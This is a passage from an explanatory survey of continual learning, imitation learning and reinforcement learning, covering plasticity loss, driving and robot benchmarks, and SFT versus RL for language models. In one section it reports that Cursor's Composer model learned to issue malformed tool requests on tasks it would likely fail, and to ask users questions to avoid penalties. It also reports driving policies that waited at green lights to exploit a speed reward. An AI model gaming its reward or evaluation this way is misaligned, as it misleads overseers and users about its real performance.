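where "wet" is 1 for a wet parcel and 0 for a dry one. Dry parcels need a force of 4, and the robot has learned w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0. Then a wet week arrives, and every parcel needs a force of 8. Both weights contribute equally to the error on a wet parcel, so gradient descent, the standard training method, raises both equally until w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 2. Wet parcels now get the right force. But when the sun returns, the robot grips dry parcels with a force of 6, half as hard again as it should.

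Setting both weights to 4 would have worked for both wet and dry parcels. Training did not find this solution because no dry parcel contributed to the loss that week. Training would find it if the new data included stored examples of dry parcels, or if the loss included a penalty for changing weights that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used method, adds such a penalty.

Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" if each weight has its own step size, the amount by which one update can move it. In the example, if w₁ moves a hundred times more slowly than w₂, training ends with w₁ at about 4.04 and w₂ at about 3.96, and the robot handles both kinds of parcel well. It is hard to learn the right step sizes for millions of weights before the wet week arrives. Javed said that developers could not add the method to an existing language model and would have to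 train a new one from scratch. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build such systems, but in the interview they described a plan and gave no results.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to go on learning from new data. A network can lose it, which is a problem even when its old skills are no longer needed. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this loss with a long series of equally hard tasks. They took 1,000 classes from ImageNet and paired them at random, so that a network might first learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 small images 250 times and was tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the final layer, which the researchers reset.

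The networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The researchers tried many network designs and settings, which affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely across a wide range of them.

Another experiment used a more modern network and small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time. At each stage the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the old network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new one's.

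In RL the decline was worse. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk with PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. As an agent improves, the data it learns from changes, which may be enough to reduce the network's ability to learn.

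### Why resetting a few units helps

Each unit in a network's hidden layers adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If its weights drift so far that the sum is negative for every input, the unit has no effect on the output, so training doesn't change it and it stays inactive. Other units become near-copies of each other. Dohare and colleagues found that most of the ant's units had become inactive. The network still has the same number of units, but fewer of them are useful for representing anything new.

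Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. For every unit it keeps a running estimate u of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |output of the unit| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Now and then the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest estimate and starts it afresh:

1. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, so that the unit responds to inputs again.
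2. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's answers do not suddenly change.
3. It protects the unit from another reset for a fixed number of updates, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise look useless.

Ordinary training then strengthens the unit's outgoing weights if its new response helps. Resets are rare. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer about every 200 updates. These resets removed the loss of plasticity in that experiment.

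Other methods besides random resets can help, although the paper's abstract suggests that some continual source of variety is necessary. L2 regularization, an old method that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the image tasks. It helped less on the ant, because the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation needed a little L2 regularization on the ant, because its results otherwise depended heavily on the exact settings.

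Training for too long before deployment can have a similar effect. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a simulated maze on a fixed set of recordings for 250,000 to 2 million steps, then let them practise in the maze. All the policies performed about equally well when practice began. The longer a policy had trained on the recordings, the fewer active units it had and the less it improved. Those trained on the recordings for 1 million steps or more hardly improved at all.

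Huang and colleagues then trained a fresh network to copy the finished policy while keeping a random part of the new network frozen. Over 16 tasks, this raised the total score after practice from 826 to 1,119 with one learning algorithm and from 831 to 1,000 with another. Individual results varied, and one simulated runner's score fell from 65 to 51. The copying experiment is better evidence than the count of active units, which only correlates with later improvement. A developer therefore cannot tell from a test score at release how well a policy will adapt.

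### When instability does more damage

Dohare and colleagues changed the ant's floor abruptly. Chua and colleagues tested gradual change, which they consider more realistic. The mass of four simulated bodies, including a humanoid, rose and fell in a noisy wave while the agents learned to walk or run. In a second environment, the slipperiness of the floor varied, and a different action sometimes replaced the one the agent chose. Methods that protect existing weights did better than methods that reset some of them. The resetting methods included continual backpropagation, which the researchers tried on the simulated bodies.

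The best protection came from keeping several copies of the weights that change at different speeds. Training changes the fastest copy, and each copy moves towards its neighbours, so the slow ones pull the fast one back towards values that have worked well for a long time. Six or nine copies worked better than three. Enlarging the unprotected networks did not work as well.

Chua and colleagues conclude that instability limits agents more than lost plasticity when change is gradual, but they didn't measure plasticity directly and ran each experiment only five times. The kind of change also matters. A mass that drifts up and down keeps returning to familiar values, so remembering what worked there helps an agent. In Dohare and colleagues' image tasks, each new pair of classes made the previous answers useless. The two results are compatible if the value of old skills depends on how likely old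 conditions are to return.

Another source of instability is the agent's estimate of future reward. Many RL algorithms train this estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times their own estimate for the next state. The next state usually resembles the current one, so raising the current state's estimate also raises the next state's. If γ is 0.9 and an increase of 1 in the current estimate raises the next by 1.2, the target rises by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Raising the estimate to its old target therefore leaves an error 8 per cent larger than before. After 100 such updates, the error is more than 2,000 times its original size.

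Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plasticity loss and unstable reward estimates in three simulated walking and running tasks with random noise in the observations or actions. On a four-legged runner with strong observation noise, the ordinary agent's reward estimates exploded and it never recovered. They conclude that in noisy environments, keeping estimates stable matters more than preserving plasticity. But on the humanoid, equally strong noise did not cause this explosion, and every method ended with about the same score. On the easiest task, noise left networks more plastic.

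Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps still helped on average, and helped more as observation noise increased. The resets remove both runaway estimates and dead units, so this result does not show which problem they fixed. Grieco and colleagues note that most proposed causes of plasticity loss have known counter-examples, and that researchers have not agreed on a cause. When a learning agent's performance declines, engineers therefore have to find the cause before they choose a remedy. They can test the agent again under old conditions to detect forgetting, compare it with a new network trained on the same data to detect lost plasticity, and check whether its estimates exceed any reward it could earn.

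### Retraining a classifier, or adapting it without labels

Supervised models can also be left fixed or trained further after deployment. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add substantial new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on both the old and new data. This avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity, but each retraining can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

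Retraining also has to wait for labels, and the old model stays in use meanwhile. At the rate of sepsis in the 2026 evaluation of Epic's model, a hospital that wanted 400 new cases would have to collect data from about 12,000 visits and determine whether the patient had sepsis in each.

If the right answers have changed, old data can delay the correction further. Suppose the warehouse raises its limit for flat packets from 3 to 5 centimetres and keeps a year of old photographs in the training set. If parcels arrive at a steady rate, 4-centimetre packets with the old label will outnumber those with the new one for another year. The developers have to remove or relabel the old examples. In a symbolic program, a programmer could change the limit itself, the kind of edit that XCON's maintainers made every day.

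Test-time adaptation uses no labels at all. A common version adjusts some of the model's weights on each new batch of images so that its predictions become more confident. It makes the entropy of the predictions smaller:

−Σ pₖ · log pₖ

Here pₖ is the model's probability for class k. With two classes, a prediction of 68 per cent has an entropy of 0.63 and one of 99 per cent has 0.06. This can help if fog or a dirty lens has made the classes harder to separate but most of the model's answers are still right. It cannot detect a new limit for flat packets, because the photographs look the same as before.

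The method reinforces whatever the model already predicts. On photographs where the background and the animal's shape conflict, it would push the cow and camel classifier's confidence from 68 per cent towards 100 per cent, while the classifier's overall accuracy in use would stay at 10 per cent.

Over time, continued adaptation can make a model less accurate than no adaptation. In 2023 Ori Press and colleagues ran several leading methods on a long stream of ImageNet images with slowly changing artificial damage. All but one eventually made the model less accurate than it would have been with its weights left alone, even though some were designed to prevent such a collapse. Each update relies on the answers of a model already changed by earlier updates, so mistakes accumulate, and a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by confidently giving every image the same label. The researchers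 found that returning the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

### Systems that update their weights in use

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published accounts of two systems that learn from their users. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

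0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make one only when p is above 25 per cent. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, and each update makes the earlier data out of date. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects responses and updates the weights in a cycle of one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

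Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, learns in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out every five hours, after tests for lost abilities. In a comparison on live users, its code stayed in place 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Programming assistance suits this approach because users respond quickly and a bad suggestion usually does them little harm, so the model can explore with little risk. The weights stay fixed between releases, and the updates pool the responses of many users. Javed told Sequoia that this falls short of a model that learns from one person's needs, and that Cursor avoids the forgetting that single examples would cause by pooling large batches. The company's figures also don't separate adaptation to changing conditions from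 the benefit of further training.

Composer's training went wrong twice. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a correctly formed request. The engineers discarded examples with malformed requests, so the model was penalized for failing a task but not for issuing a malformed request. Composer learned to issue malformed requests on tasks that it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

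Silver and Sutton argue that continual learning can make such errors easier to correct, since a reward can change in response to people's dissatisfaction. Cursor corrected both errors, but only after engineers found the faults and rewrote the reward. Until then, the model kept learning from the faulty one.

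## Rules, imitation and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

A policy that keeps receiving rewards can learn the consequences of its mistakes, unlike a policy trained by imitation, whose examples all come from an expert who did not make those mistakes. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, then steers slightly too far left and ends up with two wheels over the line. The driver never did this, so no recording shows how to get back. The policy has to extrapolate, and a poor steering choice takes the car further from anything in its training data. Researchers call this compounding error. The policy causes this distribution shift itself, so it can happen even on the road where the recordings were made.

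### How imitation errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a task, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance that the policy ever leaves the expert's course is at most Tε. Leaving it can spoil at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

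Tε · T = T²ε

For a policy that never recovers, the exact loss is easy to calculate. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then loses T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all t gives

T − (1 − ε) · (1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

The table uses an error rate of 1 per cent per step.

| Steps in the task | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, each error corrected at once |
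|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 |

Doubling a short task from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the loss, as expected if the loss grows with the square of T. The growth slows in longer tasks only because a policy cannot lose more steps than the task has. An ordinary accuracy test would give 99 per cent in every row, since it checks the policy only in situations the expert encounters.

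### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a repair called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert looks at the situations the policy reached and gives the right action for each.
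4. Developers add these answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the collection includes the situations that the policy's own errors produce. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If T is 100 steps and ε is 1 per cent, this limit is about 1 step when the expert can recover at once and 5 when recovery takes five steps. If recovery is impossible, as with a dropped vase, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

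Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Plain imitation did not improve with more recordings of a human expert, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data had no examples of what to do when Mario was already touching one. DAgger's later rounds included such positions, and its policy learned to get free.

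The method needs an expert to say what the learner should have done in thousands of situations, many of them reached through the learner's own mistakes, which is tedious for a person. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. This suggests an approach that later projects in driving and walking adopted, in which an expert with privileged information trains a learner that lacks it.

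### Everyday driving in nuPlan

Researchers have compared the three methods most directly on driving. The self-driving company Motional built nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. A planner receives the positions of everything around the car, without camera errors, and drives for 15 seconds. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed limits and distance from danger. Causing a collision usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

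Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, chose 1,118 test scenarios, known as Val14, and tried both hand-written rules and imitation. The simplest planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

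Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the safety margin, while a and δ are constants that engineers choose. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and twice the safety margin accelerates at 0.69a. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car starts to brake at 0.06a. IDM scored 77 when the surrounding cars reacted to it, while the best imitation planner scored 72.

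The researchers then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It runs the rule at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming all other road users keep a constant speed, then scores the results and follows the best path. If the simulation of that path still predicts a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92, and a version with a learned add-on for long-range forecasts won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

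The same experiments show a clear case of compounding error. One network learned to predict where the human driver would go over the next eight seconds. It scored 86 for prediction, the highest of any method, but only 54 when its predictions steered the car in reactive traffic. After half a second it was extrapolating its own errors, and in one example the car left the road. IDM scored only 38 for prediction. Adding the car's recent movements to the inputs of a simpler version of the network raised its prediction score from 69 to 72 but lowered its driving score from 51 to 38.

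PDM-Closed had some advantages in this test. Its scoring rule closely resembles the benchmark's. In the reactive version, the surrounding cars also follow IDM, so they behave much like the planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces those cars with learned, more human-like ones for this reason. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the planner in unfamiliar towns and that it cannot change lanes.

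### Reinforcement learning catches up

The first RL planners for driving used simple rewards, which were enough only where there was no other traffic. Later planners added up many separate rewards, and cars learned to exploit them. One popular reward paid the car at every moment for keeping the ideal speed, which at a red light is zero. Some policies learned to wait at green lights for the next red one. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced such rewards with a simpler one:

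reward = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty)

A penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower while the car breaks it, for instance by speeding. A collision ends the episode. The whole route is worth a fixed amount of reward, so the car cannot keep collecting more by standing still.

The simpler reward gives an untrained agent less guidance, and with small training batches it led to a score of 21 in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns, compared with 34 for the complicated reward. With batches four times as large, the score fell to 2 with the complicated reward and rose to 38 with the simple one. Large batches made it practical to spread the work over many simulators, and 300 million steps of training raised the score to 64.

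They also trained the planner on nuPlan and compared it with other planners on Val14. The two columns differ only in whether the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements or react according to IDM.

| Driver | Method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | RL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
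| Replay of the human's own drive | Recording | 93.5 | 80.3 |

When the traffic changed, the rules and the RL planner lost less than a point, but the imitation planners lost 7 to 9 points. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which the other cars never responded to the planner. The recorded human drive in the last row scores badly in reacting traffic because it cannot respond to cars that have left their original paths, so a planner that outscores it does not necessarily drive better than a person.

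On CARLA, the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73 and the RL planner CaRL scored 64. PDM-Lite receives information no real car would have, including which kind of emergency is about to happen, and it has special rules for some emergencies. An imitation planner trained to copy PDM-Lite scored 62. Newer results favour RL. *PlanRL* (2026) describes an RL planner that beat another strong rule-based driver by 8 to 21 points on older CARLA tests and also outscored CaRL. None of this tests driving in unfamiliar surroundings, since Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested in the same towns.

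### Rare situations in interPlan

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) edited nuPlan scenarios by hand to test planners outside everyday traffic. They added roadworks, crashed cars, badly parked cars and pedestrians who step into the road, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes. Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. Hallgarten had also helped to build PDM-Closed. The planners had been trained only on ordinary nuPlan data.

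| Planner | Method | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Imitation | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Imitation, choosing among generated paths | 73 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 50 | 4 |

The rule-based planners lost more than half their scores but still did best, and they failed differently from the others. In the scenarios that required a lane change, PDM-Closed never reached the right lane, but it never caused a collision and scored 62 points for driving safely. Urban Driver avoided collisions in only 47 per cent of these scenarios. At a crash site, PDM-Closed stopped behind the wrecks and waited because it could not steer round them. This resembles MYCIN's "unrecognized response" in that the planner achieves nothing but does little harm, and an observer can see which ability it lacks.

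Hallgarten and colleagues also tested language models. Models that wrote out the car's path point by point scored 16 to 22. In another setup, Llama-7B picked a manoeuvre once a second from a short list, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and PDM-Closed carried it out. This pair scored 53, although the language model often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck. With a larger Llama the score was 48, and with GPT-3.5 it was 40, which was lower than the score for the rules alone.

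*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) added rules that PDM-Closed lacked. They let the planner use neighbouring lanes, search for a new route at every step and briefly relax traffic rules when the road is blocked. The paper also added a set of typical manoeuvres taken from human driving. The resulting planner, RAD, scored 72 on interPlan. The paper's best learned planner, LAD, which builds on a small language model, scored 40, and a combination of RAD and LAD scored 74. Because interPlan has 80 scenarios, the 2-point difference between RAD and the combination amounts to fewer than two scenarios.

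Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard cases required only better lane changes, not a deeper understanding of traffic. This is good evidence that the 2024 scores were not a limit on rules in general. It is weaker evidence that RAD would cope with new situations, because its designers knew which situations interPlan contains. PDM-Closed scored 42 without having been adapted to those situations. RAD's score of 72 reflects two years of human adaptation, much as XCON's accuracy depended on the daily work of its maintainers. A fairer test of RAD would use situations chosen after its completion. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes 80 additional rare scenarios, built with interPlan's tools, that could serve this purpose.

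### Driving learned entirely from self-play

Self-play needs neither the recordings nor the scripted traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share one map. A single network controls them all, but each has its own reward weights, so some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. None can observe the others' weights, so each has to cope with neighbours whose style it does not know.

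The policy practised driving for 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. The researchers put the cost at less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, which comes to under 8,000 dollars in total. Most of the practice would have been uneventful, so the training discarded the steps where the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, which made up as much as 80 per cent of the total.

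The researchers then ran the same policy, without further training, on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. It beat the previous best planner on each benchmark, although each of those planners had been trained or hand-tuned for its benchmark. This is a stricter test than CaRL's because the policy had trained on eight artificial maps, and its training included neither the benchmarks' real road layouts nor their other cars' behaviour.

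It collided in 15 of nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. By the researchers' own analysis, nine of these collisions were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved recorded pedestrians who walked into the car, and two happened because other cars ran red lights. nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations, so a high score is not evidence that a planner stops at red lights.

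Other groups have since found weaknesses in the approach. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on the map of a real city but did not match Gigaflow's results. They traced the gap partly to policies that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem. Cars that only meet each other can settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with people. If every car in the simulator gives way to whoever arrives from the left, no cars crash and the reward does not correct the habit. The paper's remedy is to add a small amount of human driving to the training.

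Self-play can also supply the always-available expert that DAgger requires. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a Gigaflow policy to teach a second network to drive from camera images. The student drives among copies of itself, and the teacher gives the right action in every situation that results. On a benchmark with realistic images, this method scored 14.6 points higher than plain imitation and 3.1 points higher than DAgger with a single learning car. Most of the gain over plain imitation therefore came from training on the student's own mistakes.

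### Racing drones

In robotics, the usual alternative to learning is a model-based controller. Engineers write equations for how the machine moves, and a program uses them to compute the best action. Like a symbolic program, the controller depends on people describing the world correctly.

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Yunlong Song and colleagues at the University of Zurich compared this approach, known as optimal control, with RL on flying a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. In optimal control, a planner typically computes the fastest path in advance, and a controller keeps the drone on it. At racing speed, a real drone never flies exactly as the equations predict, because the air and the battery behave differently from the model. When the drone drifts wide, the controller steers it back toward the planned path, even though a new path from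 its current position might be faster.

The RL policy was rewarded for progress through the gates, with no set path to follow, and was trained in a simulator that used domain randomisation. It flew faster and more reliably than the optimal controllers, reaching 108 kilometres an hour and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity. Song and colleagues concluded that RL won because it could optimize the real objective, not because it solved the same problem better. Optimal control optimized an intermediate objective that stops being right when the model is wrong.

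The result covers a course with known gates and a clear measure of success, which suits RL unusually well. More recent work has added opponents. Racing agents trained by self-play, which had never raced against people before, beat a champion pilot in races with several drones at over 22 metres a second. They also collided half as often as agents trained alone.

### Walking on rough ground

A walking robot has to deal with ground that nobody can describe fully in advance. Model-based controllers usually assume that a foot stays where it lands and that the ground is firm. Joonho Lee and colleagues tested the alternative in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), using a four-legged robot called ANYmal. Their training combined two of the methods:

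1. In simulation, a teacher policy learned to walk by RL. It received the exact shape and slipperiness of the ground, which a real robot cannot measure.
2. A student policy learned to imitate the teacher from the recent readings of its own joints and body sensors. As in DAgger, the student did the walking and the teacher gave the right actions.

The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without further training. In the researchers' comparison, the robot walked faster on moss and mud with the learned controller than with an established model-based one. Slipping and stumbling in simulation had apparently prepared it for soft ground. OpenAI's robot hand similarly coped with a glove that nobody had simulated.

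This robot was blind, so it had to touch a step before it could react. Takahiro Miki and colleagues added distance sensors in *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (2022). Such sensors can mislead a robot, since tall grass looks like solid ground and deep snow hides the ground beneath it. Their network learned in simulation to rely on the sensor data when it matched what the robot detected through its legs, and to fall back on touch when it did not. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

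Model-based planning kept an advantage where a robot must place its feet exactly. On stepping stones, an untrained policy almost never finds a safe foothold by chance, so it gets too little reward to learn from. In 2024 Fabian Jenelten and colleagues combined a model-based planner, which chose the footholds, with a policy trained by RL, which carried out the steps and dealt with slips. *Closing the Reality Gap* reports that by 2026 companies widely used RL in simulation for walking robots.

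### Breakout with a changed layout

Learned rules did far better than deep RL on one well-known test, the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious presented Schema Networks in 2017 and tested them on this game. A Schema Network learns small rules from play. For example, it might learn that a ball moving up, with a brick directly above it, will bounce down at the next step. Each rule applies to any ball and any brick, wherever they are, like the rules with variables in a planner. To choose its actions, the program works backwards from a future reward to the movements that would bring it about.

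The researchers trained a Schema Network and A3C, a deep RL algorithm, on a simplified version of the ordinary game. They then tested both, without further training, on versions with a raised paddle, an unbreakable wall in the middle, or several balls to juggle instead of bricks. The Schema Network kept playing well and A3C mostly failed. The Schema Network had learned rules about how balls bounce, which remained true when the layout changed, while A3C had learned which movements suited the old layout.

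Kansky and colleagues designed the method and also chose changes that suited it. A ball that curved in flight would have made the program's rules false. The program also received the objects on the screen without having to identify them itself. That does not explain the whole gap, because a version of A3C that received the same information also did poorly. In Blüml and colleagues' Atari tests, receiving objects instead of pixels did not protect agents from most gameplay changes either. The harder part has been finding the objects and rules automatically in scenes more complicated than Breakout.

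### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Benchmarks change one thing at a time and keep everything else working normally. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. When Waymo's driverless taxis came to traffic lights that had gone out, some stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of the junction, where other drivers had to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service that day.

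The cars did have a rule for dark traffic signals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), they treat them as four-way stops, as California expects human drivers to do. Sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo said that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage. It attributed the problems at other signals to a sudden spike in confirmation requests, which staff could not answer quickly enough.

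A fallback of this kind works as long as few cars in the fleet need it at once, a precondition that was left unstated. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day 2 arrive, and no car waits long. If an outage raises the number to 12, the queue grows by 2 cars a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are standing in the road. Each car has met only situations it could handle, so a test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

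The outage also weakened the fallback by disrupting mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking the streets. Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional power failures, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. Like the repairs to PDM-Closed, the update came from people who had seen the failure and knew what to add.

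## Language models tuned on examples or on rewards

Developers who fine-tune a language model face much the same choice as the builders of driving and walking policies. They can train it to imitate worked answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or let it write its own answers and reward the good ones, which is reinforcement learning (RL). An influential paper of January 2025 concluded that SFT makes models memorize while RL makes them generalize. Later experiments have traced much of the difference to the examples used for SFT.

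### Two objectives

Suppose x is a problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of a worked answer. SFT makes this quantity as small as possible:

−Σₜ log P( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Tuning on examples uses the same next-token prediction as a model's first stage of training, but on worked answers. Every token counts equally in the loss, so copying the author's phrasing lowers it just as copying the decisive step does.

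RL makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ], where the model itself writes y

The reward r is usually 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Any method or wording that leads to an accepted answer earns the same reward. Developers sometimes subtract a penalty when the tuned model moves away from the starting model.

### One round of GRPO

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of a group of answers:

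1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward rᵢ.
3. The program works out how much better each answer is than the rest of its group, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those of answers with a negative Aᵢ less probable. A limit stops the push once a token's probability has changed by a set ratio.
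5. The updated model writes answers to the next problems.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, each right one gets only 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so problems that are far too easy or too hard for the current model have no effect under GRPO. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the data to explain RL's advantage, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

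Rewards can give partial credit. An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, trained small models to translate Swiss legal texts, using groups of four translations. A translation earned up to 1 point for resembling the reference text, and up to 1.5 points for putting the reasoning and the translation in the right places. RL improved the translations more than SFT did. However, the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, so the experiment does not show how either method copes with changed conditions.

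### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested both methods under changed rules in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompts stated these values in both cases. In a navigation task, the model followed written instructions through New York. It had to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

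The researchers first gave the model some SFT. They then continued training that model with either SFT or RL (here PPO), using equal amounts of computation for each. The table gives results under the changed rules. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
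| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance gave a similar pattern. At the start, the card-playing model solved 23.6 per cent of hands with red cards. After training on black cards only, it solved 41.2 per cent with RL and 13.7 per cent with SFT. The navigation model succeeded on 3 of 18 routes in nine cities around the world at the start (16.7 per cent), 14 after RL (77.8 per cent) and 2 after SFT (11.1 per cent).

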